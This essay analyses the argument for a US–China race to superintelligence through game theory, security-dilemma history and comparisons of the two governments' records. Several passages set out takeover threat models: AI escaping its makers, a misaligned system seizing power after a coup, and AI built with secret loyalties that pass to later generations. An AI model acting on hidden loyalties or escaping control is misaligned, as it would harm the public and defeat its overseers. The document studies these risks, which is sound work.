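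The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI, Claude, even though he puts the probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify anyone taking that risk. He writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways", and he would prefer global restraint that removed that possibility.

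He defends Anthropic by comparing the world as it is with a world without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the second. This defence doesn't require Anthropic to be the most careful company. He thinks a leading company can do good that outsiders can't easily do, such as setting an example in testing for danger and credibly sharing evidence of it. He thinks this good probably outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race, though he says he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also doesn't think his choice depends on it, since a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm on balance.

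This is more careful than "we are the good ones", but it relies on a judgement that an employee of another company could also make by picturing the industry without her employer and feeling worse. Critics of Anthropic doubt the judgement itself, arguing that leading AI companies do harm by default because they intensify the race, and that Anthropic is no exception. Carlsmith also mentions complaints that the company has pushed the frontier of AI capabilities, revised its safety policy and used secret non-disparagement agreements. Others think that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, or that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers.

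Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that working at Anthropic will distort his views, through like-minded colleagues, salary and equity. He published his main opinions before he joined, and he plans to keep in touch with people who disagree and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. These precautions make him less likely to keep approving of the company if it stops deserving approval. One reader asked under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race, and whether investors would replace its chief executive if he tried. Carlsmith accepts that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Writing down the conditions in advance would help with the first question, because the company would then find it harder to explain the evidence away later.

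### Equal confidence and unequal evidence

An advocate of racing can accept nearly all of this and reply that two people may be equally confident without having equally good evidence. Suppose two students disagree about whether the library is open tonight, and each is 90% sure. One read today's notice on the door, and the other remembers last year's hours. After they share their evidence, the first has no reason to drop to 50%, and neither Elga nor Christensen would ask her to, because the two students are not peers on this question.

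When rivals accuse each other of the same thing, the accusation can also be truer of one than of the other. During the Cold War, Americans and Russians each thought the other's government deceived its people, but the Soviet government controlled the press and imprisoned dissidents to a degree that the American government didn't. The Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, written as the two countries entered new talks on nuclear weapons, warned American diplomats against treating the Soviet Union as a mirror image of their own country. A critic who assumes that Washington and Beijing must be equally mistaken because they make the same argument makes a similar mistake.

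The reply succeeds if the advocate really has better evidence, and she can use Bayes' rule to check each item. Her leaders' promises are weak evidence, because the leaders would have made them whatever they intended. A court ruling that a president resented but obeyed is stronger evidence, because such obedience would be less likely in a country whose rulers faced no limits. She can rebuild her confidence from evidence like the ruling, but not from the fact that she and her colleagues already felt sure.

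## When each side's racing makes the other's premise true

A country's decision to race may depend on whether its rival is racing. Suppose the United States speeds up its AI programme because China is speeding up, and China speeds up because the United States is. Each government's adviser can truthfully report that the other side is racing, but only because the other side has acted on the racing argument. Similarly, bank customers who rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so are right that there is a run, but their withdrawals add to it.

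The rival premise combines two claims, that Y is racing and that Y will keep racing whatever X does. If each side races only because the other does, the first claim is true and the second is false. Satellite photographs of new data centres can support the first claim, but they can't show what Y would do if X stopped.

Advocates sometimes assume that Beijing reasons as Washington does. If so, China's case for racing also depends on the premise that its rival will race, and a verified American halt would make that premise false. China would then lose this reason to race, but it might still race for the chance to win unopposed. Whether a halt would work therefore depends on whether China is racing because it fears being left behind or because it wants to get ahead.

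### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described this kind of circle in 1950 and named it the security dilemma. Groups that fear attack gather power to protect themselves, which makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours gather power too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended.

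The dilemma gets worse when governments don't realize they are in it. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said it was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. By this reasoning, if the Soviet Union objected to the treaty, it must be planning an attack. But Jervis points out that a state may arm in response because it is afraid.

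The same mistake can make the comparison premise seem better supported than it is. An American who thinks Beijing knows that the United States means no harm may take a Chinese crash programme as proof that China wants to dominate the world. But if a frightened China would have started the same programme, the programme is little evidence of what China would do if it won.

Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The racing argument's alternatives premise covers that possibility,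 but an advocate who doesn't defend the premise repeats the memorandum's mistake.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most. A state that could survive a rival's getting ahead can wait to see what the rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was in that position. Its supporters thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The stakes premise has a similar effect in AI, because the more decisive each government thinks coming first will be, the less willing it is to wait.

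Making defeat less harmful can therefore slow a race. Jervis discusses a proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia a fair price for their property if they left. He thought the guarantee would encourage them to stay, because they would not have to rush to leave before prices collapsed. A believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with a country if it loses might likewise make that country less desperate to win.

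### When everyone follows the argument

Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, in some situations, everyone who successfully follows it is certain to do worse, by the theory's own aims, than if nobody had. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Police are holding two bank robbers in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both inform on each other, each serves seven. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves ten. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so if both follow self-interest, both inform and serve seven years each instead of one.

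The self-interested version of the racing argument can be self-defeating in the same way. In the earlier worked example, each party had reason to race, but both would have preferred that neither did. Bayle and Locke predicted a slightly different harm, since they were worried about rulers who wrongly believed they had the true religion, whereas Parfit's definition concerns people who follow a theory without making any mistakes.

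Being self-defeating doesn't necessarily make an argument unsound. Fullhart notes that most philosophers who discuss the prisoner's dilemma accept that the correct theory of self-interest is self-defeating there. They disagree more about morality. Parfit held that no plausible moral theory could be directly collectively self-defeating. His view would count against the principle that every government ought to put its own people first, because two governments that obeyed it could leave both peoples worse off. Budolfson rejects Parfit's constraint in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024). Fullhart thinks a self-defeating theory can be consistent, guide people's actions and give us a standard for criticizing them.

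One of the cases Fullhart discusses is closer to a race that neither side wants. A patient will die unless two doctors, Slice and Patch, operate on her together. Each knows that the other is going to stay at home with a sick child, and that coming in alone would only raise the patient's hopes. Each may be right to stay at home, given what the other will do, and the patient dies. A phone call could save her, but only if each doctor would come in once he believed the other was coming.

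### Fear and temptation in the models

Jervis compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will leave first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner is also tempted, because he would do better by informing even if he were sure that the other would stay silent.

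Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They start from payoffs that fit this view and change them in three steps.

| | Neither races (each) | Lone racer | Country left behind | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
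| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race would increase several dangers, including nuclear war and the loss of control over AI. It would also weaken the safety research that is supposed to make racing tolerable. A test that exposes a dangerous model is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next.

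This change doesn't affect either country's best choice. Racing still wins by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back, and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because getting to AGI first may not let a country dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does. They are right, since racing and holding back now tie at 3 if the rival holds back. But racing is never worse in this version, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only in the last step, when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 and so turn the game into a stag hunt.

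Racing remains the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, even in the last row, where racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on that case, which they consider unrealistic. Their figures leave out their point that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If that lowered the value of mutual racing to −1, a country would do better to hold back even if it was sure that its rival would race. Holding back would then be the better choice in the last row whatever the rival did, and the game in the first row would become Chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the size of each gap means little.

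A model from the research organization RAND shows where such rankings might come from. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Let A be the value of AGI to the country that develops it first, and B its value to the other. If only one country accelerates, let x be the chance that the slower one still comes first, which is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. Let c be the cost to each country of the added danger if either of them accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

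(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. If this gain exceeds c, each country is tempted to accelerate even against a cautious rival. If it is smaller, the countries are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

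Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, all invented figures. The gain is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows the payoffs when the harm from danger is low and when it is high.

| | c = 15 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates (each) | 60 | 60 |
| Lone accelerator | 69 | 54 |
| Country left behind | 21 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (each) | 45 | 30 |

When c is 15, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When c is 30, it does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but if its rival accelerates, accelerating gets it 30 and holding back only 6. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely (24 ÷ 30) to do the same. So modest distrust can start a race even when neither side would want to accelerate if the other held back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding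 of the dangers and have ways to coordinate.

In all their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. But this result assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If the added danger took more points from the second racer than the 24 it gained by racing, that country should hold back even against a racing rival, as A should in the worked example when the victories were worth 55 and 45. An advocate who says a country must answer racing with racing therefore needs an estimate of how much danger the second racer adds.

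Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose anew in each round until AGI arrives. Each can then hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If c is 15 and we ignore any profits the countries make along the way, a country that breaks the arrangement gets 69 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, both countries race from then on and each gets 45. Keeping to the arrangement is worth 60, which is better as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that round is below 62.5%.

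In practice, a round lasts as long as it takes one country to notice that the other has sped up. If that takes a month, the threat can keep working until AGI is very close, but if it takes two years, the threat may fail much earlier.

### What the assumptions behind racing imply

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to think the race would be extremely dangerous. They grant advocates of racing two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

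The first danger is war. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict limited. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to work in secret, but the construction and energy use would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Spying could let a rival keep up, but stopping the spying would give that rival more reason to attack.

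The second danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage over everyone else's AI as well, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even a system that stayed under control would give its operators the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a coup far more likely and might end liberal democracy in the United States. It could also undermine the best support for the comparison premise, which is that courts and voters limit American leaders. An advocate who prefers an American victory for that reason has to explain how those limits would survive it.

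This argument works well against someone who accepts both assumptions, but other advocates can reject one of them. Anthropic, for instance, expects a continuing contest rather than a decisive victory, though that gives it less reason to fear coming second. The argument about war also works only if a state that cares most about survival would be willing to attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman think such a state might do so if it believed the fighting would stay limited. That is possible, but a cautious government might well decide that attacking was the greater risk.

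The danger of racing also doesn't settle what a country should do on its own. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers that as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would then build superintelligence.

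Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, which makes the situation a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 80% in the example above. Katzke and Futerman infer that the countries could cooperate even if their checks on each other were far from perfect. But they chose the 10 to illustrate the argument, and someone who thinks racing is less dangerous would use a lower number and so demand much better checks.

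### Whether the rival would go on "whatever we do"

The decision in Katzke and Futerman's example depends on the 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. That chance could fall below 10% if the United States held back under an agreement that China could verify, and the United States would then do better not to build. American racing could also make China more determined to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races may convince its opponent to believe it must race too, which would make the case for racing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

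The usual reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it treats the rival's choice as independent of ours. That makes sense for robbers in separate cells, but governments watch each other and adjust. Return to the case where c is 15, and suppose the rival will certainly race if we do. Racing then gets us 45. Holding back gets us 60 if the rival also holds back and 21 if it doesn't, so holding back is better if the rival is more than about 62% likely to do the same. Below that, we should race, even though our racing guarantees that the rival does too.

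Governments can also reduce what they lose if a rival cheats. Jervis suggests dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before going further. Two governments might each delay one large training run for three months, and delay the next only if both had kept their word. Neither would risk falling from 60 to 21 all at once.

A rival may also be racing because it is mistaken about its own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. A city would hardly be justified in joining in just because others are doing it. Grace complains that people give up on coordination because they assume the incentives favour racing, so nobody will stop. If the incentives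 don't favour racing, evidence about what is inside the horse might persuade a rival to stop even if promises could not.

The claim that rivals will race "whatever we do" is more likely to be true when a small AI company makes it than when the US government does. If one of a dozen companies stops, the other eleven still face competition from one another, but China would lose its main competitor if the United States stopped.

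An advocate may be right that racing is better than standing aside while China wins, but the alternatives premise therefore also requires her to show that racing is better than offering to stop if China does. She could argue that neither side would allow the inspections such an agreement requires, because they might reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this problem often prevents arms control and would probably prevent an agreement covering all military AI. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would need enormous data centres distinct from most civilian ones. They add that this could change if developers learned to train such systems on scattered computers or with much less computing power.

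### Rivals who race regardless

An advocate can reply that some rivals would race whatever anyone else did. A government might want to dominate the world, or might want the economic benefits of AI too much to stop. Jervis takes the first possibility seriously. British leaders thought Hitler had only limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and they tried to satisfy those grievances. Their policy would have suited a merely insecure Germany, but it helped a real aggressor destroy much of Europe.

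Even against a determined rival, a country may have options besides racing. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The threats would include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they are unsure whether it is worth the danger. If projects became secure against hacking and covert sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, so deterrence might not last.

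A government that is racing can learn very little about its rival's motives from seeing the rival race too, because a frightened rival and one determined to race regardless would both do so. It can learn more from the order of events. A frightened rival should speed up after its opponent does and ease off when its opponent slows down. If the rival started first, or sped up while its opponent was slowing, fear of that opponent is a poorer explanation.

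A small, verified pause would be a better test. Suppose a frightened rival would match it with 70% probability, and a determined one with 10% probability, just for show. Starting from even odds, a matching pause would raise the probability that the rival is frightened to 87.5%, and a refusal would lower it to 25%. The test would be more convincing if matching the pause required the rival to give something up, such as by letting inspectors into its largest data centres. But refusing to admit inspectors would be weaker evidence of determination, since a frightened government also has secrets to protect.

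The government could also look at what its rival builds. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is less severe when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. Heavy spending on securing its own networks would suggest that the rival is frightened more than heavy spending on breaking into other people's would. AI makes this sign hard to read, because a system that finds flaws in software can help with either. A rival that slowed down after gaining a comfortable lead would be more revealing, since a government racing only out of fear would then have less reason to continue.

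Even a correct answer might later become wrong. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that no inspection can guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. An advocate could therefore accept a pause and still insist that her country keep the chips and researchers it would need to start again. Her counterpart in Beijing would want the same, and each would have to convince the other that these reserves were not preparations for a sudden sprint.

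## Whether one side's victory would be worse

Even if a rival will race regardless, a country gains by winning only if the rival's victory would be worse than its own. Evidence can help test this premise, but people first have to decide what "worse" means. Someone choosing between two hospitals could get different answers depending on whether they ask which has fewer deaths, which treats patients with more respect, or which one former patients recommend.

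### By what standard

One standard is respect for rights, but much depends on which rights the judge counts. An American who ranks governments by whether they hold competitive elections has almost decided the question in advance, because the Chinese Communist Party rejects such elections on principle. A Chinese official who ranks them by how many people they have lifted out of poverty has almost decided it in China's favor. The governments are split in a similar way over the two main United Nations human rights covenants. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has ratified the second and only signed the first. But both have ratified the conventions against genocide and torture, so neither can easily object to a judge who counts massacres and torture victims.

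One could instead compare the two sides on welfare, such as how long people live and whether they have enough to eat. China does well by this standard. The World Bank credits it with bringing close to 800 million people out of extreme poverty in four decades, and its people now live about as long as Americans, who are several times richer. But these figures reflect how a government treats its own citizens, and a decisive victory would also give the winner power over everyone else.

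That is a reason to ask people in third countries such as Kenya, who bear the risk of a race they didn't choose, which victory they would prefer. Neither government can object that the other chose the judges. But the answers depend on what news people get and on who is in office in Washington and Beijing at the time.

A judge could also ask how likely the winner would be to notice and correct its mistakes. Aschenbrenner relies on this standard, and it suits anyone who is unsure which values are right. An adviser in Beijing could accept it too, and would say that the party gave up Mao's economic policies within a few years of his death, without an election. The two advisers would then disagree about which system repairs serious harm sooner, a question historians can investigate. The standard matters most if victory is permanent, because no outsider could then force a correction.

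A judge who wants both advisers to accept the verdict should probably start by comparing how much killing, torture and hunger there is under each government, and how well each corrects its mistakes. Elections and courts can count as possible causes of good conduct, but having them shouldn't make a government better by definition.

### What unchecked governments have done

The worst Chinese case is the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed about 30 million people by a common estimate. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on these reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued for two more years. The economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a famine like this, because journalists report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore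 it.

Another of Sen's comparisons is less favorable to democracy. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that nearly four million more people were dying each year in India than would have died at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths outnumbered those in the Chinese famine. Elections and newspapers seem to be much better at stopping sudden disasters than slow ones.

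The record on mass killing is more lopsided. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, and he attributed only a small share of those deaths to democracies. Many scholars think his totals are too high, but half his figure for undemocratic governments would still be far larger than his figure for democracies.

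China's present government kills far fewer people than Mao's did, but it still imprisons very large numbers. In *World Report 2026*, Human Rights Watch estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs are still unjustly imprisoned in Xinjiang, and reports that nobody has been held accountable for crimes against humanity there. It also describes the forced assimilation of Tibetans and the persecution of government critics.

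A 2024 essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, explains how AI already serves this kind of rule. Police in Xinjiang match faces, irises and even people's way of walking against a biometric database. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered one police app and found that it flagged people for things like using a lot of electricity. The essay concludes that China has "the will and the means to transform the world into what it wants". Its evidence about surveillance inside China supports a fear of what Beijing would do to people it governed. That evidence does much less to show that Beijing wants to govern everyone, though the essay tends to treat the two as one claim.

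Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100 for freedom and China 9. China's total includes −2 out of 40 for political rights. A score can fall below zero because Freedom House subtracts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory to destroy a culture or tip the political balance.

The adviser in Beijing may distrust Freedom House, an American organization that long depended on US government grants. IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* points out that Freedom House bases its method on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. That may do little to persuade him, because China voted for the declaration under the Nationalist government that the Communists overthrew a year later. He would find it harder to dismiss the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in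 Sweden, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. The institute's yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), places China in the lowest group, with North Korea and Myanmar.

Freedom House's 72-point difference doesn't belong in the earlier worked example, where one victory had to be 13.9 points better than the other to justify racing. Freedom House rates how free people are now. The example requires an estimate of how much better the whole world would fare after one side's victory than after the other's, which no index measures.

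### American decline in 2025 and 2026

The same indexes also show the United States getting worse. They disagree about how much.

| Measure | Before | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 (previous edition) | 81 (2026 edition) | 4% |
| Bright Line Watch, experts' average (0–100) | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) | 10% |
| V-Dem, liberal democracy (0–1) | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 (2025) | 28% |

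The United States lost three points in Freedom House's ratings, tied with one other country for the largest drop among the 88 rated Free. At that rate, it would take 24 years to fall to China's score. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports ratings of US democracy by political scientists at American universities. Their average rating fell to 53 in April 2025 and then recovered half of what it had lost.

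V-Dem's index fell furthest partly because it gives weight to whether the legislature restrains the executive. Nord and colleagues report that its score for this fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, the lowest level in more than a century. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders. The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Hungary's Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do comparable damage.

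The courts' score held up better, falling from 0.90 to 0.84. The Supreme Court also ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, which could support an American's confidence in her own system. Trump called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs" and then imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues say that he in effect got around the court, but he still looked for another legal basis, which a ruler with no limits wouldn't need. They also report that the administration refused to follow court orders in other cases. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey in which federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors put the rule of law at its lowest in at least a decade.

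Nord and colleagues called the November 2026 congressional elections decisive. V-Dem re-rates elections only in years when they are held, so its 2025 score still relied on the 2024 vote, which was free and fair. Some signs before the 2026 vote were bad. In September ODIHR (2026), which monitors elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said it regretted that the United States had not invited observers. Campaign Legal Center's *What are the key takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections?* accuses the administration of an unprecedented attempt to interfere before the vote.

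Trump's party then lost both chambers. Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54 and won about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026) concludes that attempts to subvert the vote failed. A sceptic might discount what that think tank and the Campaign Legal Center say about interference, because the first is liberal and the second fought the administration in court. The result is harder to discount, because a government able to rig the vote would be very unlikely to lose by so much.

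This is the best recent evidence for the American side on correcting mistakes, because nothing like it can happen in China. But it doesn't show that the damage will be undone. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump keeps his veto for two years after that. Poland's voters removed the governing party in 2023, yet Nord and colleagues still rate the country as less democratic than it was in 2015. If decisive AI arrived before January 2029, it would arrive under the present administration, and the state of American democracy that year would matter more than its average record over a century.

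### People who have no vote

Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine depends on hungry people being able to vote. In 1943, a famine killed perhaps three million people in Bengal, which was then under British rule. Britain was a democracy, but Bengalis couldn't vote its government out. Most of the people Rummel thought democracies had killed were also foreigners, many of them civilians in bombed cities. Even inside a democracy, protection has extended only to people who could vote. Nord and colleagues note that most analysts date real democracy in the United States only from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting.

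After a decisive American victory, most of humanity would be in the Bengalis' position. Anyone who claims that an American victory would be better for the world therefore has to show that American voters and courts would restrain the United States abroad, since how it treats Americans is not enough to support the claim.

The United States has a mixed record abroad. It helped to overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953 and invaded Iraq in 2003. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) mentions an American strike in Venezuela on 3 January 2026. The United States was also involved in a war with Iran that November, according to PBS News' *World leaders who sparred with Trump express mix of relief, caution* (2026). China hasn't fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. For most of that time, though, it couldn't have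 fought one far from its borders, so its restraint may be due more to the limits of its navy than to its intentions.

The United States also has the better example of what a democracy does with overwhelming power over others. In 1945 it alone had the atomic bomb, and it governed Japan and, with Britain and France, western Germany. Within a decade both had elected governments of their own. The motives weren't all generous, since Americans wanted their soldiers home and their government wanted allies against the Soviet Union. A country that won the race decisively wouldn't need allies, so it would have one less reason to give up control.

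People in third countries lean slightly towards the United States over China. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries that included Kenya and Brazil, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. Pew did the interviews in early 2025, before the strike on Venezuela and the Iran war, so the American lead may have shrunk. The question was also only about regulating AI, and trusting a government to do that is very different from wanting it to have power over one's own country. Gallup has found that more people around the world disapprove than approve of each country.

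A ten-point lead slightly supports the comparison premise. The European figure is a problem for the alternatives premise, because it suggests that many people who prefer Washington to Beijing would like neither to win.

### Seizing power with AI

American institutions might also not survive victory. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many other people to cooperate. For instance, in August 1991 hardliners in Moscow sent troops against the Russian parliament, but the commanders wouldn't storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs people who might refuse.

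Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officers and civil servants, who owe loyalty to the constitution, with AI systems built to obey that leader personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that buyers don't detect. If those systems helped design the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might spread through an army that believed it had bought obedient systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only weaker systems.

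Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test it for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. These defences take time to build and check, so a government that races may skip them. It may also concentrate the best systems in one secret project, which is close to the conditions Davidson and colleagues warn about.

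In the worked example, suppose an American victory is worth 60 if courts and elections survive it, but only 40, the same as a Chinese victory, if a small group takes over. If China is racing, America should then race only if courts and elections have at least a 65% chance of surviving. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted coup above 35% should therefore favor holding back, even if she is certain that American democracy is the better system today.

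An advocate of racing can fairly reply that a small group in Washington would have to seize power and might fail, while a small group in Beijing already holds it. The risk of a coup therefore makes an American victory less valuable, but not worse than a Chinese one unless the usurper would be worse than the Chinese Communist Party. A usurper could be worse, because the party has around 100 million members and some habits of collective decision-making, and a single person with an army of obedient machines would have neither. But China could also get such a ruler if its leader used AI to stop depending on the party.

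### How far the past can guide us

Every record described so far comes from a government that depended on its people. Even Mao needed peasants to grow food and soldiers to obey. A government with decisive AI might need nobody, and its past conduct would then be a weaker guide to its future conduct. This uncertainty is greater for the United States, because much of the good in its record comes from limits on rulers that decisive power could remove. The Chinese record shows more directly what the party does to people who can't resist it, as in Xinjiang. We can therefore be more confident that a Chinese victory would go badly for dissenters than that an American one would go well for them.

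Abundance might also make either government kinder. A ruler who feels safe has less reason to imprison critics, and a very rich one can feed the world cheaply. But some dictators have grown crueller as they became more secure, and neither advocates nor critics of racing can show which effect abundance would have.

The comparison also matters only if people still control the AI. If a system escapes its makers and disempowers everyone, it makes little difference whether they were American or Chinese. Suppose one side's victory would be 20 points worse than the other's if the winner kept control, but either winner has a 60% chance of losing it. The expected difference is then only eight points. Two people can agree completely about the Chinese government and still disagree about racing, because one thinks the AI will probably obey its makers and the other doesn't.

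The chance of keeping control of AI may depend on who wins. Suppose American developers would keep control with 50% probability and Chinese developers with 70%. If control is kept, let an American victory be worth 60 and a Chinese one 40, and let loss of control be worth nothing. The expected values are then 30 and 28, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 2. Some people expect the Chinese Communist Party to be quicker to stop a dangerous system, because it tolerates no rival for power. But officials who are afraid to report bad news are a serious hazard in such a project, as China's false harvest reports of 1959 showed, and an American engineer can at least take a warning to the newspapers. These considerations seem to me too evenly balanced for either to settle whose victory would be worse.

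A coup would also make loss of control more likely. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily have people checking it. A misaligned system would then have an easy opportunity to take power for itself.

### What would move a fair judge

Someone who believes the gap is large can say that the Chinese government holds several hundred thousand people because of their ethnicity and religion, while the American government has just lost an election that its critics feared it would steal. Even damaged limits on rulers are far better than none. The United States has also governed defeated enemies and then given them back their countries. Nobody can promise that it would do so again, but there is more reason to hope for that than for the Chinese Communist Party to give Tibet a free vote.

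Someone who thinks the gap is small can accept most of that. She would reply that American institutions protect foreigners much less than Americans, that they weakened in 2025 faster than almost anyone expected, and that decisive AI is more likely than anything else to break them. She would conclude that an American victory would probably be better, but not by enough to justify much extra danger.

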